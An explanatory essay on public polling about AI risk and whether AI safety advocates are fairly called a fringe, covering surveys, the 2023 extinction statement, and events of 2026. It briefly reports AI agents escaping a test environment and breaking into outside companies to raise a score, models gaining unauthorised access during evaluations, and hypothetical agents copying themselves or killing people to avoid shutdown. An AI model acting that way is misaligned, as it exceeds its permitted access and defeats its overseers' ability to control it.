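# Public concern about AI and the description of AI safety advocates as a fringe

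## Who AI safety advocates are and what it means to call them a fringe

AI safety advocates are people and groups who publicly argue for measures against catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some are researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, others work at research institutes and policy groups, and some protest outside the companies' offices. They worry that AI systems will soon outdo people at most intellectual work, and that nobody yet knows how to keep such systems under control. Critics have often called them a fringe, or "doomers", a mostly hostile name for people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction.

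Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is risky, and in several polls most say it could threaten humanity. Whether this makes it wrong to call AI safety advocates a fringe depends a good deal on what people mean by the word and what the public fears about AI.

### The dangers

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. In the usual example, a future system far more intelligent than its makers pursues an aim they did not intend, and kills people to stop them from switching it off. Advocates do not claim that such a system exists. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, told CNN that current models pose no extinction risk and could at worst hack into something and damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He fears a later system that improves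 itself faster than people can supervise it, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Loss of control means AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Suppose a company tests an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, inside a sealed computer network. The agent escapes and copies itself to machines elsewhere, and the company can no longer shut it down.

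Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, with the system doing what its user wants. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the possibility that a single person could build a biological weapon with an AI system's help. Semafor listed this case alongside repression by autocratic states and a seizure of power by the AI itself.

These dangers overlap, since an engineered disease could in principle kill nearly everyone, and a loss of control could cause nothing worse than a week of expensive work for some engineers. But a person can believe in one danger without believing in another, so someone who worries about AI-written fraud doesn't necessarily agree with Coxon.

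### The advocates and their estimates

Some advocates hold senior safety jobs at AI companies. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

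Organisations outside the companies include the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that combines research with advocacy, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI Policy Institute commissions polls on the subject.

In 2026, about two dozen AI safety advocates met for a picnic in a San Francisco park chosen because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. A reporter from the American business programme Marketplace found little agreement among them about what should be done. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, thought better cybersecurity would help a lot, and cited past cases of hacking and attempted weapons-building. Matthew Khoriaty, who had turned down a job at Amazon for a fellowship at a third of the pay, wanted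 heavy regulation and legal liability. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, wanted advanced AI development to stop completely.

Their estimates of the danger vary just as widely. People in the field call such an estimate "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, has put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20 per cent, and Amodei has given a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", as Ghaffary reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (2026). The title of Soares's book is at the top of the range, since it is close to a statement of certainty that everyone dies if someone builds superhuman AI. AI researchers commonly give lower estimates of a few per cent, and their median answer in a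 2023 survey was 5 per cent.

Hubinger's estimate is for everyone dying by a given date, while Amodei's has no deadline and is for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. One person could hold both estimates without contradiction.

Amodei also shows how unclear it is who belongs to the group. He runs one of the companies that the protesters want to stop, but he also argues publicly for measures against catastrophe. In his January essay he complained that "doomerism" had often been expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but also wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

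### The statement of May 2023

The movement's best-known text is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published in May 2023. The CAIS statement, as it is now called, says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On its web page, the organisers explain that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the aim was to make it common knowledge, including among the experts themselves, how many experts took those risks seriously.

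The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, along with professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

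The sentence contains no probability, date or remedy. A signatory could think extinction very unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it, much as people insure a house they do not expect to burn down. Signing it did not commit anyone to slowing AI down. Amodei has since said that he saw little sense in such proposals in 2023, because models were then too weak to act as coherent agents. The list of names is good evidence that eminent people took extinction risk seriously, but it is poor evidence for any particular estimate of the risk and no evidence for Callender's demand.

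### Four meanings of "fringe"

A view may be fringe in numbers, if only a small share of the population holds it, or fringe among experts, if only a small share of those who study or build AI hold it. It is fringe in content if it is far from common opinion about how dangerous AI is or what should be done about it. It is fringe in standing if the press, officials or institutions treat it as not deserving a serious hearing.

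People often shift from one of these meanings to another, although a view can easily be fringe in one sense but not in another. On any technical matter, a view that is rare among experts can be common among the public. Many Americans doubt that genetically modified food is safe to eat, for example, but few scientists do.

Many people can hold a view before it is politically safe to do so. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies to AI an idea from Joseph Overton, an analyst at a libertarian think tank in Michigan. In the 1990s, Overton described a "window" of positions that are politically safe to hold at a given time, which moves as people repeat ideas that once sounded extreme. According to Lichtenberg, the claim that AI could cause human extinction circulated among researchers for years but was largely absent from the floor of the US Senate. Concern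 about extinction was not rare even while it was outside the window. By July 2023, a clear majority of American voters in one poll had agreed with the CAIS statement.

A view can also have institutional standing when few experts share it. In March 2026 Harvard's Division of Science co-hosted a public lecture by Soares on his book. His near certainty of extinction is far from what most AI researchers believe, judging by their median estimate of 5 per cent, but the division's role in hosting him means the view is not fringe in standing, at least at Harvard.

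Judging whether the content of someone's views is fringe needs the most care, because their estimate of the risk and the remedy they propose may not be equally close to common opinion. Gunasekaran wants international cooperation to slow the race, which is close to what several company heads now say. Callender wants a complete stop, which would go well beyond Gunasekaran's position even if the two agreed exactly on the probability of disaster.

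A poll of the public is direct evidence of how many people share the advocates' concerns. With well-chosen questions, it can also show how far a claim or a proposed remedy is from common opinion. It cannot show what experts believe or whether officials will act, since officials may ignore a majority for years.

### July to September 2026

Much of the recent polling followed events in the summer of 2026 that put the advocates' fears on front pages. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, and Modal Labs. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and broke in to get a higher score. Altman said it was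 the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

The incident was a real but partial loss of control. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that it involved no consumer product, and that OpenAI had given the agents fewer safeguards than its public systems have because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The article also reports that Anthropic found three cases that month in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations.

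Later in July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,386 signatures. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

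Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Other accounts give 100 million as the number of views, which can include many by the same person. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Politicians of both parties responded to Coxon's posts within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell".

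On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that companies should slow the improvement of their most capable models when safeguards cannot keep up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis voiced support. Slowing down could mean delaying a training run or postponing a release, and did not amount to stopping. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the obstacles, including competition with China, the companies' pursuit of profit and opposition from President Donald Trump. Some critics also doubted the motive, saying that warnings of enormous power advertise the product and that regulation would favour the companies already leading the industry.

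The reach of Coxon's posts does not measure how many people agree with him. Lichtenberg offers two explanations for that reach. The first is that Americans had already turned against the building of data centres near their homes, so the warning reached people who were angry with the industry. The second is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible as people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, but it can also make agreement look wider than it is. A poll taken in mid-September 2026 may reflect some of that mood, so its interview dates matter when comparing it with a poll from the spring.

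### How to read a poll

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a random sample, they give every member of the population a known chance of selection, for instance by drawing postal addresses at random and inviting someone from each household. With an opt-in online panel, people sign up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards, and the pollster picks respondents from them. YouGov, whose polls appear often in this subject, uses an opt-in panel.

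Pollsters then weight the answers. If young men make up 5 per cent of the respondents and 10 per cent of adults, each young man's answer counts double. Weighting corrects only for differences the pollster knows about. If people who join online panels use AI more than other people of the same age and education, adjusting for age and education will not remove the difference. Random samples have a milder version of this problem, because many of the people invited never reply.

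The margin of error measures how far a poll result may differ from the true figure by chance. For a simple random sample of *n* people, where a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 70 per cent of 1,001 people agree with something, the margin is about 2.8 percentage points either way, and 95 out of 100 such samples would fall within their margin of the true figure. A comparison between two polls is less certain because both results are subject to sampling error. With about a thousand people in each poll and opinion nearly evenly split, the margin on the difference is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50 to 53 per cent may be due to chance alone. The formula does not account for badly worded questions or a panel that differs from the country. Pollsters who print a margin for an opt-in panel are assuming that their weighting worked.

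Who answers a survey can affect the result far more than chance does. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of the Harvard lecture. Of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the lecture, 93 per cent agreed with the CAIS statement before Soares spoke. By comparison, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it in 2023, and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The dates differ, but people who choose to attend a lecture about human extinction are not representative of either group.

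Even with a perfect sample, one question would not measure a belief. A voter may agree with the CAIS statement because she expects extinction, or because she thinks it very unlikely but worth preventing. Another may be thinking of AI fraud, or may tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out (acquiescence bias). Respondents also don't have to say what should get less attention so that AI risk can get more.

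Some people's answers are also not firmly held. After the Harvard event, which lasted about an hour, 9 of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the danger, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The groups were tiny, Soares both spoke at the event and co-wrote the study, and some listeners may have felt pressure to please. Still, an opinion that changes within an hour was probably not firmly held. Pollsters can get a better sense of what people firmly believe by asking in several ways: whether they agree with a statement, which of two opposed statements they prefer, how likely they think an outcome is, and where they would rank it among the country's other problems.

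## The case that the label no longer fits

The argument that polls have made the label false has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To call a group fringe is to say that few people share its central concern.
2. Most Americans say that AI may endanger humanity.
3. The central concern of AI safety advocates is that AI may endanger humanity.
4. So it is false to call AI safety advocates a fringe, at least in the United States.

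People seldom lay out the argument this way. They tend to arrive at it after seeing a poll that contradicts what they assumed about everyone else.

### Surprise at the polls in 2023

*AI’s Moment is Here. Let’s Get it Right* (2023), an essay in Humanist Perspectives, discusses a survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds. Concern about AI risk had seemed "relatively fringe" to the essayist. He had expected Americans to have little opinion about the risks, because the technology had moved so fast, and to oppose regulation, because they tend to favour free markets. The survey found that 52 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. He called the results "a bit of a shock" and told AI safety researchers that "the public now shares many of your concerns". *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a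 scholarly article that uses the same survey as a baseline for American opinion on AI policy, describes the data as nationally representative.

The essayist also applies the argument to proposed remedies. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. Many observers found this far too drastic. The essayist answered that 56 per cent of Americans at least somewhat supported a global ban on data centres big enough to train AI smarter than humans. This puts one of Yudkowsky's proposals closer to common opinion, but none of the essay's results concern airstrikes.

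In April 2023, YouGov published a poll of 20,810 American adults in which 46 per cent were somewhat or very concerned about AI ending the human race. In an online discussion of the poll, several people who already worried about AI were astonished. One said support was much higher than they would ever have imagined. Another thought there had been a "fire alarm" for AI after all, contrary to Yudkowsky's prediction. He had argued in 2017 that no single event would ever show everyone at once that it was socially acceptable to worry about AI, as a fire alarm does for people in a smoky room.

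Others in the discussion were unconvinced. One warned that poll answers about an unfamiliar subject don't affect how anyone votes. Another recalled a survey in which more than half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, yet support for Europe's green parties had not surged. The best reply was that most people have no settled belief on most topics, so a poll can at least indicate which way they will lean if the issue becomes prominent.

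Some also objected that YouGov's question about pausing AI development mentioned a thousand technology leaders who wanted a pause, but nobody who opposed one. YouGov then tested three versions of the question, including one that left out the leaders and one that gave both sides. Between 58 and 61 per cent supported a pause in each version, down from 69 per cent in the original poll, so the slanted wording had not created the majority.

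### The preference cascade

If about half of Americans were worried about AI in 2023, it is odd that people who followed the subject closely thought the worry was rare. One explanation is that many worried people kept quiet. In a preference cascade, people hide a view because they think few others share it, until a public event makes some of them bold enough to speak. Each person who speaks then makes it easier for the next. Timur Kuran, one of the two scholars who developed the idea of the availability cascade, used a similar model to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the participants.

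Suppose that all ten people in an office privately think AI could kill everyone, but each expects the others to find the idea absurd. The first will say so whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak once two colleagues have spoken. The fourth needs three, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first person speaks, so a visitor would conclude that one person in ten is worried.

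Then a well-known researcher resigns in protest, and the second person becomes slightly braver, needing only one colleague to have spoken first instead of two. The second person speaks, which makes two speakers, enough for the third person to join, then the fourth, and so on until all ten have spoken. Nobody in the office has changed their mind about AI, and nobody else has become braver, though the visitor would think the office had been converted.

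Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and shares the advocates' fears, has applied the idea of a preference cascade to the events of 2026. He thinks warnings and political attention accelerated after the Hugging Face break-in and reached a tipping point when Coxon resigned. He does not explicitly say that the fringe label is false, but a preference cascade would explain how it could have been false for years without anyone noticing.

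Mowshowitz gives some evidence that people were hiding their views. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, interviewed current and former employees of AI companies about extinction risk, and most of those who spoke were former employees. Mowshowitz thinks this is mainly because company culture discourages current staff from discussing the subject, and in some cases because they lack permission. He is hardly neutral about the companies, but what happened at Anthropic after Coxon's posts fits the model well. Hubinger backed Coxon publicly, and so did two other safety researchers there, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, according to Lichtenberg. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

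The model fits voters less well. An engineer who says her employer's AI may kill everyone risks her career, and a senator may fear ridicule. A retired teacher has little to lose by saying the same thing, and her silence may only mean that nobody asked her. Interconnects, another newsletter on AI, offers a simpler explanation even for the surge of talk in September 2026, which is that fear attracts an audience because it is the simplest story and hard to ignore.

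An availability cascade, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it, can look much the same from outside. Polls taken before the event help to tell the two apart. A belief that people were hiding should already be common in anonymous surveys, while one that spread by repetition should be rare in them until the talk begins. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 44 per cent at least somewhat agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The belief was already common three years before Coxon resigned, though his posts may still have spread it further.

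A more direct approach would be to ask people what they think others believe about AI and compare their guesses with the polls. Nobody seems to have published such a study of either citizens or legislators. Researchers surveyed local American policymakers about AI in 2022 and 2023, but asked about their own expectations and preferences. Politicians do misjudge the public on other issues. In 2014, political scientists surveyed 1,858 state legislative politicians and found that they overestimated how conservative their constituents were, possibly because conservative citizens contacted them more often. Politicians could make a similar mistake about AI, but it is hard to say in which direction, since they hear from both industry lobbyists and worried voters.

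### Politicians in September 2026

Some politicians have begun to express the advocates' views. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a socialist, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as siding with "doomers" and noted that the position did not fit the usual division between left and right.

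On 15 September, Sanders spoke in Washington at the "Pro-Human Assembly", organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI development. Steve Bannon, a nationalist who had advised Trump in the White House, spoke directly after him. The nearly 300 people there included actors, clergy and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots (WKAR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026). Sanders warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and escape human control, and he called regulation "as American as apple pie". The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan, *Hit the brakes*, 2026).

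Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, wrote that the summit showed the limits of the agreement, since the speakers wanted stronger safeguards but differed on what those should be. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and knowledge, and to send Chinese nationals in the laboratories home. Although he shared a stage with AI safety advocates and wanted some of the same restrictions, Bannon also told the audience, "We're not doomers".

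In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative columnist argued that when a democratic socialist and a free-market conservative "diagnose the same disease", the symptoms are probably too obvious to ignore. The argument has some force, because party loyalty can't explain why the two agree. But they may agree because both distrust large technology companies, which would tell us little about what AI will do. The dangers he lists are lost jobs, lost privacy and the power of a few rich men, and a reader could accept all of them and still find the idea that AI could cause human extinction absurd.

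Members of Congress were uneasy well before September. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, recounts a House subcommittee's roundtable in April, where lawmakers of both parties described their anxieties. One worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. Another asked whether it should be illegal for AI to put a person's likeness in pornography, and a third feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers kill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Coxon's resignation then "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were already preparing a safety bill.

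Soares says he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In an interview with the magazine Intelligencer, which Mowshowitz quotes, he described going to Washington that month to meet one representative. As more members heard about the meeting, they took a conference room and left the door open. About six came through, asking how much time was left and what they should do. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who is sponsoring the superintelligence ban with Sanders, came to take extinction risk seriously by reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book.

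The Senate has also held a hearing on "rogue AI". One of the few people to write about it at length, a pseudonymous commentator who sympathises with the advocates, thought every senator present wanted new legislation and stricter liability for developers. Most seemed to understand why a system that builds its own successor might become harder to control, though they did not necessarily discuss extinction.

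All this is good evidence that the advocates are losing their fringe standing in Congress, but weak evidence about how many people agree with them. Six representatives are a small share of the 435 in the House, an advocacy group chose the speakers at the assembly, and Soares is describing his own success.

### What majority agreement can prove

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The easiest to reject is the definition of a fringe, since it considers only how many people hold a view. A critic who calls Soares fringe may mean that few experts agree with him or that his views are extreme, and a poll on whether AI "may" endanger humanity can't settle either charge. A voter who puts the danger at 1 per cent and an advocate who puts it at 95 per cent could both answer yes. The argument also works only to the extent that the public and the advocates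 fear the same thing.

The argument also claims more than it needs, since refuting the statement that few people share a fear doesn't require a majority who do. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely. That is a minority, but it must be tens of millions of voters nationally, which nobody would normally call a few. Someone who thinks the larger polls exaggerate could discount them heavily and still find that the belief is not fringe in numbers.

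The fear could be widespread and still be mistaken. Lichtenberg wrote of the response to Coxon that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly", and there is a respectable theory behind the phrase. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. If 10,001 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each person's chance is only 49 per cent, the majority will be wrong just as often, so a large crowd can magnify its members' slight tendency towards error as well as towards truth.

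There is little reason to think that the public is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong about extinction from AI. People are fairly good at judging whether prices have gone up because they shop every week, but nobody has had practice at predicting what a superintelligent machine would do. People also don't form their opinions independently. Lichtenberg himself describes information cascades, in which people see that many others hold a belief and copy them instead of using their own judgement. If a thousand people copied the first ten, their agreement is no better evidence than the judgement of those ten.

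### The nuclear freeze and genetically modified food

Most Americans agreed with the nuclear freeze campaigners, even though the government dismissed them. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In a New York Times and CBS News poll in spring 1982, 72 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, though most opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union ahead. That June, up to a million people demonstrated in New York for disarmament. In the autumn, voters approved the proposal in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot.

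Supporters of the nuclear freeze were not a fringe by any count. President Ronald Reagan nevertheless told a meeting of veterans in October 1982 that the movement was inspired by people who wanted to weaken America and were manipulating honest people who wanted peace. He could accept that the public was sincerely worried and still treat the organisers as disreputable, much as someone today might respect voters' unease about AI and call Soares a crank. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate set one aside that October by 58 to 40. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

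The support of 72 per cent of voters did not settle whether a nuclear freeze was wise, either. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, favoured a freeze, while Reagan's officials argued that it would preserve a Soviet advantage. Voters still had to weigh the two sides' arguments about missiles and inspections.

The public and scientists disagree far more sharply about genetically modified food. In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked American adults and members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the country's largest general scientific society, whether genetically modified food was generally safe to eat. Only 37 per cent of the adults thought it was safe and 57 per cent thought it was unsafe, while 88 per cent of the scientists thought it was safe. A 2016 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that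 food from genetically modified crops was riskier to human health than food from conventional ones.

The argument about AI also applies to genetically modified food. Most Americans shared the central concern of the people who campaigned against it, so those campaigners were not a fringe in numbers. But they were a fringe among experts, and they were very probably wrong about the danger.

Prominent experts are on both sides of the debate about AI, which makes it more like the freeze than like genetically modified food in one important way. Scientists can also test a modified crop, and people have eaten such crops for decades, but nobody can yet test the future systems that AI safety advocates fear. An expert's confidence that those systems will be safe, or that they will kill everyone, therefore deserves less weight than a biologist's confidence about modified maize.

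### The claim to a hearing

An advocate can accept all of this and reply that the polls were never meant to prove a forecast. People use the word "fringe" to justify not listening, and if a large part of the public shares a worry, elected officials should listen to and answer those who voice it. Sanders came close to this reply at the assembly when he complained that "the public has had virtually no input" into a technology that is transforming the world. His objection is to how decisions are made, and it would apply even if the technology turned out to be harmless.

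In the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), respondents in politically competitive areas estimated on average that federal officials make the decision most Americans would make only 35 per cent of the time. Steven Kull, the programme's director, named the risks of AI among the issues on which the public broadly agrees but Congress has failed to act.

A democracy can respond to a public worry without endorsing it. In 2016 Congress required food companies to disclose genetically modified ingredients, although most scientists thought the food was safe. The disclosures gave voters who distrusted the food a way to avoid it.

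The reply is sound, but popularity is only one reason to listen to someone. If a single engineer says a bridge is about to fall, the city should inspect it, even if every commuter thinks it is fine. Advocates with serious evidence deserved a hearing in 2015, when hardly anyone agreed with them, and they would still deserve one if public opinion turned against them.

Officials can give advocates a hearing without agreeing with them. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN in September 2026 that he supported guardrails but that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. Advocates may disagree, but he gave a reason they can dispute. Trump came much closer to refusing to listen when he wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX".

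## The case that the label still fits

By calling the danger a hoax, Trump accused advocates of lying, which is a different charge from saying that few people agree with them. Critics often make several charges at once: that few experts share the fear, that a small circle taught it to the public, that the movement is a rich network or a cult, that its warnings are advertising, and that hardly anyone comes to its protests. Some of these charges concern whether the view is rare, while others concern whether it is true or whether its holders profit from it. A drug company profits when people believe that its vaccine works, but that belief may still be common and correct.

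### Opinion within the industry

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Wall Street Journal reporters found people talking about the end of humanity at Bible study groups and family dinners. In the same article, which Hindustan Times carried, they called the view that AI will lead to human extinction "a fringe opinion among industry experts". They added that even some of those who think AI could be capable of destroying humanity consider this unlikely and preventable.

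The article also suggests why people who work with AI might be less afraid than people who read about it. Sean Byrnes, an investor who coaches executives at young technology companies, told the reporters that chief executives see AI's mistakes up close, so fears for humanity's survival feel far-fetched to them. None of the dozen or so chief executives he spoke to at a San Francisco Bay Area event that Thursday took the threat seriously.

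A dozen people at one event are a tiny sample, and running a technology company doesn't make someone an expert on what future AI systems could do. The reporters gave no figure for industry experts as a whole.

Many advocates could accept the Journal's sentence anyway, because it describes people who think AI *will* cause extinction. That would include Soares but not Hinton, who has put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent and so thinks AI will probably not kill everyone.

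Read this way, the sentence is also compatible with considerable alarm. If an airline's engineers put the chance of a crash at 5 per cent, passengers would take little comfort from hearing that only a fringe of the engineers expected one.

A critic can answer that engineers base their figures on aircraft that have flown, while estimates of extinction depend on arguments about systems that nobody has built. The peer-reviewed article *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examines the unstated assumptions behind those arguments. It also describes how they have spread in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the CAIS statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. In October 2024 the Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice for AI. Even if few experts believe AI will cause extinction,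 European officials have clearly listened to the warnings.

### Where the public got its fears

An essayist in the British magazine Prospect grants that alarm about AI has spread widely, but objects to how it spread. The essayist found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation could set off a panic in 2026 over claims the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and thought journalists had shown "dismayingly" little interest in where the claims came from. The BBC Newsnight presenter Victoria Derbyshire replied "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton told the programme on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable".

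The essayist writes, "We have been groomed for years to respond in this way." People grew up with stories of artificial beings that turn on their makers, from *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. Technology companies then encouraged the belief that their founders are geniuses who build things nobody else can understand. By that logic, only the builders can judge the danger, so reporters treat their warnings as inside knowledge and stop asking for evidence.

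Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complained in the essay about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, reporters believe industry figures whether they promise paradise or predict doom, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". She wants to hear from many other kinds of expert.

This is a stronger argument than a complaint about media hype. If a small circle taught millions of people the same fear, a poll of those millions mainly measures how far the circle's opinion has spread. The millions would be like the people who copy the first ten in an information cascade. Bender's criticism also changes who counts as an expert. Advocates might be a fringe among linguists, cognitive scientists and scholars of technology policy even if they were common among the engineers who build AI. The essayist quotes several such people but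 doesn't count them.

The essay is less convincing about consciousness. The essayist notes that very few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI systems are conscious, but Hinton could be wrong about that and still be right about the danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a higher test score, and the effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not they were conscious.

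David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, thinks rich donors manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with "propaganda money", according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). As evidence, he cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* describes one way the money might influence news coverage. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports, and places fellows in newsrooms such as Bloomberg and NBC News for up to two years. A significant part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

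The payments are a fair reason to read the articles carefully, but they don't show that the articles changed anyone's mind. China and the United States also differ in press freedom, economic growth and much else, so Sacks's comparison can't isolate the effect of donations. A better test would compare countries where donors spent heavily with similar countries where they did not.

The industry has plenty of money for persuasion too. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Marketing agencies working for its sister organisation, Build American AI, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading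 the Future Super PAC* describes this campaign and jokes that the AI industry would have a much better image if anyone could buy reach like Coxon's.

Advocates can also reply that people learn most of what they know about smoking or the ozone layer from a small group of specialists, and that being taught a belief is no evidence that the belief is false.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, disputes that the public adopted the donors' fears about AI. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and it supplied much of the early money for AI safety. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about", and that people worry instead about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If he is right, the donors did not manufacture the public's unease. But this reply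 to Sacks also weakens the argument from the polls, because advocates could claim less public support for their own fear.

### The network and the cult

The accusation that advocates are a self-interested clique goes back at least to 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He borrowed an economists' theory about Prohibition. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought drink was evil, while bootleggers benefited because it left the trade to them. Andreessen thought AI regulation would go the same way, with sincere believers giving cover to companies that wanted protection from competitors. He cited the banking reform of 2010, which reformers intended to restrain the largest banks, and wrote that those banks grew much larger afterward.

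He also called the movement a cult and compared it to millenarian sects, which expect a world-transforming catastrophe that only the devout can avert or survive. He said researchers who take a salary to study AI risk are "paid to be doomers".

Two Dossier articles from autumn 2026 criticize the call to "pace the frontier". One accuses Amodei and his allies of wanting a cartel, arguing that new rules would impose costs smaller rivals could not afford. The other divides "doomers" into two camps, the effective altruists of the Bay Area and companies such as Anthropic, and concludes that both want the right people in charge. Vice President JD Vance also suggested that the campaign for regulation might be a "Trojan horse" for the largest companies.

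Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. She estimates that these donors have given more than $1 billion in total, and concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots. Sacks calls it the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

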